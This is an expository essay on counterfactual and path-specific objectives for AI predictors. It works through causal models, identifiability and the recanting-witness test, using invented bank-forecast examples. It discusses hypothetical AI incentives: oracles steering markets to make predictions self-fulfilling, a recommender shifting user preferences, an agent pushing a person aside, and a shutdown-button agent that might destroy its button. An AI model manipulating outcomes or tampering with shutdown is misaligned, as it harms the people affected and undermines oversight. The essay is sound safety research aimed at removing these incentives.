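# Defined but not identifiable: counterfactual objectives computed inside an AI's own causal model

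## Causal models, counterfactuals and predictors that affect what they predict

A counterfactual objective grades an AI system on what would have happened under a condition that did not hold, for instance on how a share price would have moved had nobody read the system's forecast. AI safety researchers proposed such objectives because a system graded on real consequences can gain by steering them. One version, the path-specific objective, counts an output's consequences along some causal paths and leaves out those along others. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) states that these path-specific effects, except those within a single time step, are "not identifiable from experiments". This seems to conflict with the paper's method, which computes exactly these effects "in this model in simulation".

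Both statements can be true. A complete causal model gives every counterfactual a value, because it contains all the functions and probabilities needed to compute one. But no number of experiments can determine the whole model, and two models that agree on every experiment can give the same counterfactual different values.

### A causal model with two variables

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model (SCM) as having four parts: background or "noise" variables, which stand for everything outside the model; variables inside the model; for each inside variable, a function that computes it from its direct causes and its noise; and a probability distribution over the noise.

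Suppose that on some mornings a bank publishes a forecast that a certain share will rise. Let X be 1 if the forecast appears and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the share has risen by the evening and 0 if it hasn't. The function for X copies its noise term, which stands for whatever leads the analysts to publish. The function for Y takes X and a noise term with three possible values, one for each type of morning. The invented counts below, for 100 mornings, give the noise distribution.

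| Type of morning | Mornings | Forecast appears on | Y if X = 1 | Y if X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rises anyway | 30 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Share follows the forecast | 40 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Share does not rise anyway | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The two noise terms are correlated. Good news about the company reaches both the analysts and the investors, so the forecast appears far more often on mornings when the share would have risen anyway. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that some authors reserve the name SCM for models whose noise terms are independent, and Farquhar and colleagues include independence in their definition. This assumption is stronger than it looks, but the present example doesn't depend on it.

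An intervention, written do(X=1), replaces the function for X with the constant 1 and leaves the function for Y and the noise distribution unchanged. In the example, a regulator would intervene by ordering the bank to publish every morning, whatever the analysts think. The calculation assumes that investors keep reacting to the forecast as before. If they learn of the order and stop trusting the bank, the function for Y has changed too and the model gives the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this assumption autonomy and note that real systems do not always satisfy it.

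Three kinds of question have three different answers here.

Someone who only watches can ask how often the share rises on mornings when the forecast appears. There are 50 such mornings, and the share rises on 44 of them, or 88% (24 on which it would have risen anyway and 20 on which it follows the forecast). This is a question about seeing, which can be answered without assuming anything about what causes what.

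The regulator asks how often the share would rise if the forecast appeared every morning, which is a question about doing. All 100 mornings now count, and the share rises on 30 + 40 = 70 of them, or 70%. The two answers differ by 18 points because the observer's answer mixes the effect of the good news with the effect of the forecast.

If the forecast appeared this morning and the share rose, an investor might ask whether the share would have risen without the forecast. This is a counterfactual, a question about imagining. To answer it, we first keep only the noise values that fit what happened, which leaves the 24 mornings of the "rises anyway" type and the 20 of the "follows" type. We then set X to 0, hold the noise fixed, and compute Y again. The share still rises on 24 of the 44 mornings, or about 55%. When we withhold the forecast without first selecting the noise values, the share rises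 under do(X=0) on only 30% of mornings. The figures differ because the investor is asking about this particular morning, and the price rise is evidence about which type of morning it was.

Wang and colleagues borrow an example from an earlier textbook to show how far the effect of an intervention can differ from a counterfactual. Somebody offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As an intervention, calling tails instead of heads doesn't change your expected winnings, because either call wins half the time. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you the full $10,000.

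### What a distribution, a causal network and an SCM each contain

The three kinds of question need three kinds of model. A probability distribution over X and Y is a list of four frequencies: 44% of mornings have a forecast and a rise, 6% have a forecast but no rise, 6% have a rise but no forecast, and 44% have neither. These frequencies are enough to answer the observer's question but not the regulator's, because the same four could arise if the forecast had no effect and the news accounted for the whole correlation.

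A causal Bayesian network adds what happens under interventions. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, by Yang and Bareinboim, describes it as a graph of the causal arrows paired with a family of distributions, one for every intervention on the variables. For the bank, these would include the 70% under do(X=1) and the 30% under do(X=0). A randomised trial could in principle supply these numbers by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether the forecast appears, then counting the outcomes in each case.

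The network doesn't specify which mornings make up the 70 and which make up the 30. In the table, the 30 are all among the 70, because the forecast doesn't drive the price down on any type of morning. This depends on the functions and the noise, and only the SCM records it. Wang and colleagues note that one can always build a structural model to match a given causal network, but that the model is generally not unique. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains that experiments can't supply the missing information in practice, because nobody can re-run a trial on patients who took a drug to see how the same patients would have fared without it.

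None of this is an obstacle for someone who has the SCM. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who knows the mechanisms can read off or simulate any causal quantity, and they suggest this may be feasible in molecular biology and Newtonian physics. But they call obtaining a full SCM essentially hopeless in many practical settings, and they expect particular difficulty where people are part of the system, which is the case when people read the forecasts.

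### Accuracy and influence

In the AI safety literature, an "oracle" is an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers still affect the world when people read them, so restricting a powerful system to answering questions does not stop it from influencing events. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with fictional companies whose profits respond to published predictions. Once a prediction is published, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned without one, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 without a prediction and the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 7.8.

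So the honest estimate of the undisturbed profit turns out wrong once published. An oracle graded on the gap between its prediction and the actual profit scores better if it allows for the prediction's own effect. Here, the only figure that comes true when published is 10.5 (70% of 6 is 4.2, 60% of 10.5 is 6.3, and 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5). Publishing it gives the oracle a perfect score and the company 75% more profit than it would have earned without a forecast, although nobody asked the oracle to raise profit.

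When a prediction affects its own outcome, often more than one answer would come true. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describe a widely trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise; if it predicts a fall, they sell and prices fall. Both answers would be equally accurate, but the oracle's choice decides which way the market goes. Having it choose whichever answer is better for people would require writing human values into a machine, which is the problem oracles were meant to avoid.

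When some possible outcomes are more predictable than others, a predictor rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to bring about the more predictable ones. Forecasters commonly use proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to whoever reports the true probability. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules also give higher expected scores when the true distribution is more extreme. Suppose that a published forecast of 50% leaves investors hesitant, so that the share rises half the time, while a forecast of 90% sets off enough buying to make it rise nine times in ten. Both forecasts are correct when published. Under the usual squared-error rule, the expected penalty is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% forecast, so a predictor that maximises its score publishes 90% and moves the market. The same incentive exists wherever forecasts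 affect the outcomes they predict, and Hudson mentions inflation, crime and mortality. The general term for forecasts affecting outcomes in this way, performative prediction, comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

It is less clear whether a trained system would exploit this. A model trained on historical data, which its predictions did not affect, is not rewarded for influence during training. Rubi and Johannes think it uncertain how such a model would generalise to a setting where people read its output. It might predict what will actually happen, or what would happen without the prediction. Hudson lists several ways the incentive could still arise. A model might search over possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score. Selection among competing models, by a training procedure or by the market, could favour those that happen to make their own predictions come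 true. A model trained only on historical data might continue to maximise accuracy once its predictions can influence outcomes, and future training methods might not use gradient updates. The scoring rule therefore creates the incentive, but concluding that a trained system would act on it requires a further assumption about training.

### Scoring a predictor as if its influence did not exist

The remedy discussed in this work lets the output affect the world but excludes some of its effects from the score. If a forecast's effect on the market doesn't change the predictor's score, the predictor has no incentive to choose a forecast to move the market.

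Jessica Taylor's 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* is an early general version, and formalises an idea she credits to Chris Olah. An agent's action may affect a channel, and an outcome depends on both the action and the channel. The agent should choose the action that gives the best outcome, ignoring the action's effect through the channel. Taylor's rule draws the channel's state from the distribution that the agent's own policy produces, then evaluates each action as if that state were fixed from outside. A policy is acceptable if it comes out best by this test.

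Her example has a shutdown button as the channel. The agent can shut down at once, press the button itself and then shut down, make ten paperclips (which leads people to press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If the button is unpressed, utility is the number of paperclips. If it is pressed, utility is 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button oneself, and 0 for the other two actions. When the agent takes the state of the button as given, destroying it is never the best choice, because nine paperclips are worse than ten, and neither is pressing it, because 5 is less than 10. That leaves shutting down and making ten paperclips, and neither is stable alone. If the agent shuts down, the button stays unpressed, so it should have made paperclips. If it makes paperclips, the button gets pressed, so it should have shut down. The solution is to randomize between the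 two, with equal probability given these numbers. This is odd behavior, but the agent no longer has a reason to tamper with the button.

In Taylor's rule, the state of the channel is a fresh draw from a distribution, not the state the channel would have had in the same circumstances with the same noise. This distinction matters when determining which objectives depend on unidentifiable quantities. A comment under the post gives an example. A fair coin decides whether the button will be pressed, and the agent sees the coin before it makes either a paperclip, which is worth something only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which is worth something only if it is not. Ideally, the agent would base its choice on the coin. But if paperclips are worth more than staples, the rule has it make a paperclip every time, because the coin it has seen carries no information about a separate draw.

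Armstrong and O'Rourke applied the remedy to prediction. Their counterfactual oracle gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. The designers achieve this by occasionally hiding an answer from everyone and rewarding the oracle only in those cases. For the company above, the oracle answers 6, which is what the company would earn if nobody read the answer. The drawback is that the company earns 7.8 when the public does read it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with 26 companies and a small neural network, the oracle's error fell to zero when its answer stayed hidden but remained above zero when the public saw it.

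"If nobody read it" is one of several possible reference cases, and the meaning of the answer depends on which is chosen. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that predicts a world in which it does not exist, and object that people there would want to build another oracle and ask it the same question. They also consider a world in which a simpler system with fixed probabilities has answered instead. In the terms of the path-specific literature, these are different default outputs. A forecast made relative to no output and one made relative to a consensus figure can differ even if neither carries an incentive to manipulate.

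Later work represents the counterfactual in a model instead of producing it in the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy but not in the other, and the reward is attached only to the unread copy. In the design of *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers are hidden only in the agent's planning world, the internal model it uses to work out what to do. Nobody has to withhold a real answer, but there are then no real unread answers to check the oracle against, so the accuracy of the score depends on the accuracy of the model.

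Farquhar and colleagues generalise these proposals. They call part of the environment "delicate" when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent maximises the effect of its action on reward along the paths that avoid the delicate part, assuming that part behaves as it would have under a default action. An agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate part, meaning that it has no incentive to influence that part to get more reward. They treat Taylor's rule as a special case that mostly concerns single-step decisions.

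A toy problem from the paper shows how this differs from a penalty. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person and earns 10. For the path-specific agent, the designers compute the reward as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. The short way then earns nothing, even after a push, so the agent goes the long way round. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short way, because it still responds to the delicate state even though it has no reason to change it.

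An agent with no incentive to influence something may still influence it. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender system whose users grow fonder of whatever it shows them. Their objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused a little drift. The method makes an agent safe only where the delicate part is what they call stable, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. They think it plausible that political beliefs are stable, since these already withstand pressure from many directions, but they consider stability hard to prove.

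In both experiments, the environment was a computer program. Its designers had written every function, so they could rerun it with one influence removed and observe the result. No such program exists for a real market or readership, so a predictor there would have to compute its objective in a causal model it had learned from data.

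## When a model gives a path-specific counterfactual a value

A quantity is defined in a model if the model gives it exactly one value. It is also identifiable if every other model that satisfies the same assumptions and agrees with the same data gives it that value.

In an acyclic model, no variable causes itself through a loop of other variables. Once the noise values are set, we can work through the variables in causal order and compute each one from its direct causes and its noise. Every setting of the noise therefore has exactly one solution, a general fact stated in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024). An intervention replaces a function with a constant, which can't create a loop, so outcomes under interventions have values too.

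A nested counterfactual mixes values from two such computations, one for each intervention. It therefore needs a rule saying which function receives which value.

### Switching off paths

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, supplied the rule, starting from a medical problem. A drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To separate the drug's effect from the aspirin's, a researcher could give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare treated with untreated patients. Pearl calls the result the controlled direct effect. The natural direct effect is what the drug would do if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The two effects differ, for example, for a patient who uses aspirin only when treated and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. This patient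 would take no aspirin without the drug, so the natural direct effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is not zero, because the drug works when the patient is given a fixed dose of aspirin.

The effect that runs through the aspirin is harder to isolate because the drug also acts directly, and there is no variable on the direct arrow that a researcher could hold fixed. Pearl's solution was to deactivate paths instead of fixing variables. One of his examples resembles the forecaster's problem: a firm wants to know what a decision would earn if it hid the decision from a competitor. The competitor would then do whatever it would have done without the decision, rather than take some specified action, while the decision would have all its other effects. In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger describes such an effect roughly as how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if the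 change travelled only along the chosen path, and notes that the structural equations contain the facts about it.

Pearl's construction, Definition 8 in the paper, needs a model, a reference value and a new value for the cause, and a list of the arrows that stay active. We first compute every variable under the reference value and store the results. Next, in each function, we replace every argument that arrives along an inactive arrow with its stored value. Then we set the cause to its new value, recompute everything in the altered model with the same noise, and subtract the outcome under the reference value.

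Pearl demonstrates this on a model with three equations. With some simple functions filled in, they might read:

- Z = X + noise
- W = Z + X
- Y = Z × W

Suppose we want the effect of X on Y along only the path from X to Z to W to Y. The direct arrows from X to W and from Z to Y are then inactive. Let the reference value of X be 0, the new value 1, and the noise 1. Under the reference value, Z = 1, W = 1 and Y = 1. When we set X to 1, Z rises to 2, because the arrow from X to Z is active. We compute W from the new Z but the old X, so W = 2 + 0 = 2. We compute Y from the new W but the old Z, so Y = 1 × 2 = 2. The path-specific effect is 2 − 1 = 1. With all arrows active, W would be 3, Y would be 6, and the total effect would be 5.

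During this calculation Z has two values at once, 2 where it feeds W and 1 where it feeds Y. This cannot happen in any single course of events, and no experiment could produce it by setting X. The result is still an ordinary number, computed from the functions and the noise.

### From an effect to an objective

Farquhar and colleagues turn Pearl's effect into something an agent can maximise. Their agent acts over many time steps, and a model with open decisions in it isn't yet a complete SCM. They complete it by filling in a policy for the later steps, the one the agent currently expects to follow, and a default action for the present step. The path-specific objective for an action a is then the path-specific effect of a on total reward U, relative to the default action d, for a given setting of the noise:

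objective(a) = effect of a relative to d on U, along the active arrows only

In the setting they care about, the inactive arrows are all those that lead into the delicate part of the environment, Z, from the agent's actions and from the rest of the environment, starting at the moment of decision. The definition then simplifies. Write Z(d) for the value Z would have under the default action, and U(a, Z(d)) for the reward when the agent does a but Z has that value. Up to a constant,

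objective(a) = U(a, Z(d))

with the same noise in both parts. The constant is the reward under the default action, which Pearl's definition subtracts. Since it is the same for every candidate action, it cannot change which one comes out best, and the figures below leave it out.

Someone who has the whole model can compute the objective like this:

1. Draw a value for every noise term.
2. Set the output to the default, compute every variable in causal order, and store the results.
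3. Set the output to the candidate and compute every variable again with the same noise. Where a function takes an argument along a cut arrow, give it the stored value.
4. Record the score.
5. Repeat with new noise and average the scores. If the noise has only a few possible values, go through all of them and weight each score by its probability.

The agent picks the candidate with the highest average. The calculation is counterfactual because step 3 reuses the noise from step 2. Taylor's rule would break the link between the two runs because it draws the state of the channel again.

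### Model I

Suppose the bank now leaves its forecasting to an AI system. The system's output A is 0 if it withholds its forecast, and 1 or 2 if it publishes one of two forecasts it has prepared. The readers' response W is 1 if they buy the share and 0 if they don't. When A = 0, W equals e, the readers' mood that day, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

In Model I, Forecast 1 does not change the readers' decision, so W = e. Forecast 2 reverses it, so W = 1 − e, meaning that readers who would have bought do not, and vice versa.

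Z is the readers' opinion of the company, also 1 or 0. It copies W, because people who have just bought a share tend to think well of the company. The designers regard this opinion as delicate. The system's score U is 1 if the readers' response W matches their opinion Z and 0 if it doesn't, plus 0.1 if the system publishes anything. To remove the incentive to influence readers' opinions, the designers cut the arrow from W to Z and choose "withhold" as the default output. The arrows from A to W, W to U, Z to U, and A to U (for the 0.1) stay active.

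The noise has only two possible values, so the whole calculation fits in a table.

| Output A | Mood e | Response W | Opinion Z, as under A = 0 | Score U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (withhold) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (withhold) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The objective is 1 for withholding, 1.1 for forecast 1 and 0.1 for forecast 2, so the system publishes forecast 1. Subtracting the default's score, as in Pearl's definition, gives 0, 0.1 and −0.9.

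Both forecasts would score 1.1 on an ordinary objective, because in the real world the readers' opinion always agrees with their response, whatever the system publishes. The path-specific objective instead compares the readers' response to a forecast with the opinion they would have formed without it. According to Model I, the response and that opinion never match after forecast 2.

### What the value depends on

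The figures 1, 1.1 and 0.1 depend on the functions, the noise distribution, the default output and the choice of active arrows. The objective has no value until someone specifies all four.

The choice of default output can change which forecast the system publishes, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical setting. If the designers had chosen forecast 2 as the default, the stored opinion would be 1 − e. Withholding would then score 0, forecast 1 would score 0.1 and forecast 2 would score 1.1. The system would publish forecast 2 instead of forecast 1, even though the world and its readers are the same. Farquhar and colleagues allow any default action in their definition but point out that some give more useful comparisons than others. They consider it most principled to take the default from a policy the designers trust. They also require that the default not depend on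 the policy the agent is currently learning, because the usual convergence results for the training algorithm would not apply otherwise.

If no arrows are cut, both forecasts score 1.1, so the scores give the system no basis for choosing between them. The designers have to decide which arrows to cut, based on what they count as improper influence, because the causal model doesn't determine that.

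In Model I, unusually, the noise distribution doesn't matter, because each output gets the same score in either mood. In the three-equation example above, the path-specific effect equals the noise term, so its mean is the mean of the noise distribution. When several noise terms are correlated, the objective can also depend on their joint distribution.

The functions matter most and are the hardest to check. Forecast 2 would score 1.1 if it left the readers' decision unchanged instead of reversing it. Model I specifies what the same readers, in the same mood, would do under each of two outputs, but they only ever see one. A Model II that matches its predictions for every experiment can give the two forecasts different scores.

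A path-specific counterfactual can also have a value that the agent cannot compute. Farquhar and colleagues mention environments where the agent sees only part of the state and so cannot work out the objective itself, although its designers can if they know the hidden part. The model determines whether the objective is defined, but evaluating it also requires knowledge of the current situation.

### Probabilities without a coupling

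Many predictors contain no structural functions, only a probability distribution over the next word, price or response for each input. Suppose such a predictor has every probability in the bank example exactly right. The readers buy with probability 50% whether the bank withholds the forecast, publishes forecast 1 or publishes forecast 2, and their opinion always follows their response. These probabilities are everything that a causal Bayesian network for the example would contain.

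To score forecast 2, the system also needs the probability p that readers respond to forecast 2 as they would have responded to no forecast. The objective for forecast 2 is then p + 0.1. Two fair coins can agree any fraction of the time, from never to always, and each remains fair. So p can be anything from 0 to 1, and the objective anything from 0.1 to 1.1. More data about the readers wouldn't help, because the system already has every probability in its model right, and nothing in the model corresponds to p.

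The missing information is a coupling, a joint distribution over the values that one variable would take under different interventions. An SCM always contains one, because its functions use the same noise under every intervention. In Model I, the coupling gives p = 0 for forecast 2. If the system instead treated the two responses as independent coin tosses, p would be one half and the objective would be 0.6.

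Language models are the clearest practical case. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities. A program then picks a token at random with those probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues observe that the definition of a language model doesn't specify how the program makes this random choice. Any method that uses the right probabilities gives the same answer about what the model tends to write, before or after it is modified. But what a particular text would have been if the modified model had written it depends on the method.

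They use the Gumbel-max trick to turn the language model into an SCM. For each possible token, the program draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total, so each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. Once the random numbers are fixed, the text is fully determined. To find the counterfactual version of an existing text, one samples random numbers that would have produced it and reruns the modified model with the same numbers. Oberst and Sontag had already used this construction in reinforcement learning, in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019).

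An invented example shows how much a counterfactual's value can depend on the method used to compute it. A model completes the sentence "The share will ..." with "rise", "fall" or "hold", each with probability one third. Someone then modifies the model so that "rise" has probability one half, and "fall" and "hold" have one quarter each. If the original model wrote "hold", what would the modified model have written?

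With Gumbel-max, the answer is "hold" with probability three quarters and "rise" with probability one quarter. It is never "fall", because the modification didn't raise "fall" relative to "hold". If "hold" had the higher total before, it still does.

Another common method lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the word under a random point. In the original model, "hold" covers the last third of the line. In the modified model, with the words in the same order, "rise" runs from 0 to 0.5, "fall" from 0.5 to 0.75, and "hold" from 0.75 to 1. A point in the last third therefore lands on "hold" three quarters of the time, on "fall" a quarter of the time, and never on "rise". Both methods match both models' probabilities, but they give different counterfactuals for this text.

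Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that several natural choices exist and that theirs requires some justification. They justify it partly by simplicity and partly by precedent. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled human choices as adding random noise to the value of each option and picking the highest. Thurstone used normally distributed noise, but they prove that the noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution if the model is to reproduce the softmax probabilities. The proof determines the noise distribution within Thurstone's scheme but doesn't justify the scheme itself. They then applied the method to models such as GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b and found that common editing techniques have side effects. For instance, an edit aimed at gender also changed unrelated completions. Their comparisons between an original text and its counterfactual depend on the Gumbel coupling.

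If the system in the bank example uses Gumbel-max to model its readers, the objective has a value. The probabilities of buying and not buying are the same under all three outputs, so with the same random numbers the readers respond the same way to each output. The objective is therefore 1 for withholding and 1.1 for either forecast, whereas Model I gave forecast 2 a score of 0.1. One could look up a language model's sampling method in its code, but readers have no sampling code to check.

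### Where no value exists

Even a complete model leaves some counterfactual quantities undefined. This can happen when a quantity is conditioned on an event x that has probability zero in the model. The conditional probability of y given x is the probability of both divided by the probability of x, so it becomes zero divided by zero. A system trained to match conditional probabilities would not be penalized for giving an arbitrary answer in this case.

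This can happen to a predictor that treats "nobody reads this forecast" as evidence when everything it has learned implies that somebody always does. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) design a system that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language by Bayesian updating on a fixed dataset. They claim a unique answer only where the condition and the data together have positive probability under the system's prior.

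Unlike conditioning, the intervention do(A=0) has a definite result even in a model where the system publishes every day, because it replaces the function for A. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) relies on this to define forecasts that are conditional on an action. For actions that will never occur, it takes the probability from an intervention on the action, so that the probability exists in every case. However, the value then comes from a part of the model that has never been tested.

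Bengio and colleagues also want their predictor to answer questions about interventions on its own published output. They acknowledge that their formal language does not yet include such expressions. They suggest treating an intervention as conditioning on an additional variable and leave the details to future work. The requirement of positive probability would then presumably apply to that variable too.

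The same problem arises in an SCM when we ask about a particular day. To work out what would have happened on a day when the readers bought the share and thought badly of the company, we first have to find noise values that fit those facts. Model I has none, because opinion always copies response, so the question has no answer there, although real readers do sometimes regret a purchase. The path-specific objective as computed above avoids this problem because it averages over the noise without conditioning on any observed response.

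Loops are another cause. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a cyclic model can have several solutions for the same noise. Suppose the readers' opinion still copies their response, but after forecast 1 their response also copies their opinion. Then both can be 1 or both can be 0, and the model doesn't determine which. If after forecast 2 the response is instead the opposite of the opinion, there is no solution, because the two would have to be both equal and different.

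The path-specific objective still has a value in this case, because the designers have cut the arrow from response to opinion, which breaks the loop. The opinion takes its stored value e, the response becomes e after forecast 1 and 1 − e after forecast 2, and the scores are again 1.1 and 0.1. The stored value exists only because the readers' behaviour without a forecast contains no loop.

The usual way to avoid loops is to give every variable a time, so that today's opinion affects tomorrow's response, which affects the opinion of the day after. Bengio and colleagues require that no cause in their causal models come later than its effect. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a unique solution exists even if the sequence of variables never ends, as in a text with no maximum length, provided that every chain of causes has a beginning.

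A forecast that must account for its own influence reintroduces a loop, even when the world has none. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast correct if it equals the distribution that results from publishing it. A correct forecast is therefore a fixed point, like the profit figure of 10.5 in Armstrong and O'Rorke's example, and a fixed point may not exist.

In their stylised epidemic example, a forecaster publishes the probability that there will be many Covid-19 infections. If the published probability is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. A forecast of 80% therefore makes the true probability zero, and a forecast of 20% makes it one. No number from 0 to 1 is a correct forecast. The example depends on the sudden switch at one half. If the true probability changed continuously with the published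 one, the intermediate value theorem would guarantee at least one correct forecast.

In the epidemic example, a researcher could publish every possible forecast, record what follows, and know the effect of each one precisely. There would still be no correct forecast, so perfect experimental knowledge of a system does not guarantee that every quantity someone names in it has a value.

Several fixed points create the opposite problem. Bengio and colleagues impose the same condition on their system, which must publish a probability that the predictor would still give after taking the publication into account. They note that several numbers may satisfy this condition, or none. In their view, the ambiguity arises only when the surrounding software has to choose a number to publish, since the predictor gives a definite prediction of what would happen if it published any given number. The same choice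 arose with the stock-market oracle, and the rule for making it has to be based on something other than accuracy.

A path-specific objective with a default like "withhold" involves no such search, because the reference case doesn't depend on what the system publishes. Such a search is needed if the designers define the default by the system's own behaviour. Taylor's rule does this, which is why her agent had to randomise between shutting down and making paperclips.

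## What data can and cannot settle about the value

Model I gives forecast 1 an objective of 1.1 and forecast 2 an objective of 0.1. Checking these figures against real readers would require data that rule out every model with different figures. Identifiability is the question of whether such data can exist.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines identifiability relative to a quantity, a class of models and a kind of data. The class contains every causal model that the researcher's assumptions allow, which in this paper means models that share a graph. The data are probability distributions that the researcher knows exactly, so sample size doesn't matter. The quantity is identifiable if every model in the class that produces these distributions gives it the same value. Two models in the class that produce the same distributions but give the quantity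 different values are enough to prove that it is not identifiable.

How much the regulator can learn from the bank's first 100 mornings depends on the kind of data and on the assumptions. The regulator can use a randomised trial, but not the passive records, to find out how often the share would rise if the forecast always appeared.

It is harder to answer the investor's question of whether a share that rose after a forecast would have risen anyway. The trial shows that without a forecast the share would rise on 30 mornings in 100. In the passive records, 6 of those are mornings when the bank published nothing, so the other 24 must be among the 50 mornings with a forecast. The share actually rose on 44 of those 50, but the data don't show how many of the 24 are among the 44. If the researcher assumes that the forecast never pushes the price down, all 24 are, and the answer is 24 out of 44,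 or 55%. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 18 out of 44, or 41%.

Whether an objective is defined depends on a single model, so we needed only Model I to show that this one is. We can't learn from Model I alone whether the objective is identifiable, because that depends on which other models fit the same data.

### Model II

Model II differs from Model I only in the function that determines W. Forecast 1 now reverses the readers' decision and forecast 2 leaves it unchanged, so W = 1 − e when A = 1, and W = e when A = 2. As in Model I, W = e when the bank withholds the forecast.

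The table works through the experiments in which the two models could differ. Each cell lists the readers' response, their opinion and the score.

| Experiment | Model I, mood 0 | Model I, mood 1 | Model II, mood 0 | Model II, mood 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Publish forecast 1 | 0, 0, 1.1 | 1, 1, 1.1 | 1, 1, 1.1 | 0, 0, 1.1 |
| Publish forecast 2 | 1, 1, 1.1 | 0, 0, 1.1 | 0, 0, 1.1 | 1, 1, 1.1 |
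| Publish forecast 1, hold opinion at 1 | 0, 1, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1.1 | 1, 1, 1.1 | 0, 1, 0.1 |
| Publish forecast 2, hold opinion at 1 | 1, 1, 1.1 | 0, 1, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1.1 |

In every row, the two models produce the same pair of results, sometimes with the moods swapped. Nobody records the mood, and each mood occurs half the time. A researcher who runs one of these experiments on many mornings therefore sees each result on half of them, whichever model is true.

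Holding the opinion at 0 instead of 1 works the same way. If the researcher fixes the readers' response, the two models agree because the mood no longer affects anything and all their other functions are the same. Passive records are a mixture of the first three rows, in proportions that depend on how often the bank publishes each forecast, so they also agree across the two models, provided that the choice of output doesn't depend on the mood.

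The path-specific objective differs between the two models. The stored opinion is e in both, because both give W = e when the bank withholds. In Model II, the response to forecast 1 is 1 − e, which never matches the stored opinion, so forecast 1 scores 0.1. The response to forecast 2 is e, which always matches, so forecast 2 scores 1.1. Withholding still scores 1, so forecast 2 is now the best output. Because the two forecasts have swapped scores, a system that relied on the wrong model would choose the worst of the three outputs.

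The swap occurs because the two models couple W differently across outputs. Write W(a) for the readers' response under output a. In both models W(0), W(1) and W(2) are fair coins, but the coin that always agrees with the one for withholding is the coin for forecast 1 in Model I and the coin for forecast 2 in Model II. The objective for a published forecast a is the probability that W(a) equals W(0), plus 0.1. This probability concerns the responses under two outputs on the same morning, but each experiment reveals the response under only one output on one morning.

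Models I and II are also the extremes of a range. Suppose chance decides each morning which of them applies. If each applies half the time, both forecasts score 0.6 and the system does best to withhold. Each of the three outputs is therefore best in some model that passes every experimental test.

Someone who could record the mood before publication would be able to tell the two models apart. Under the definition Avin and colleagues use, nobody can observe or experiment on a noise term, so recording the mood would make it an ordinary variable in a larger model. This would settle the value only if the mood were the only source of unpredictability in the readers' responses, because any unrecorded influence could couple those responses in more than one way.

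### The recanting witness

Avin and colleagues found a test that anyone can apply to the graph alone, without knowing the functions. They look for a variable, other than the cause itself, that meets three conditions:

- an active path leads from the cause to the variable;
- an active path leads from the variable to the outcome;
- another path from the variable to the outcome contains a cut arrow.

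Such a variable is called a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. It takes the value it would have under the new output along the active path, and the value it would have under the default along the cut path.

The readers' response W meets all three conditions. The output A affects W along an active arrow. W affects the score U directly, along another active arrow, and also through the readers' opinion, along a path whose first arrow the designers have cut.

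If there is a recanting witness, the path-specific effect is not identifiable, even from the results of all possible experiments. If there is none and the variables' noise terms are independent of each other, those results do identify it.

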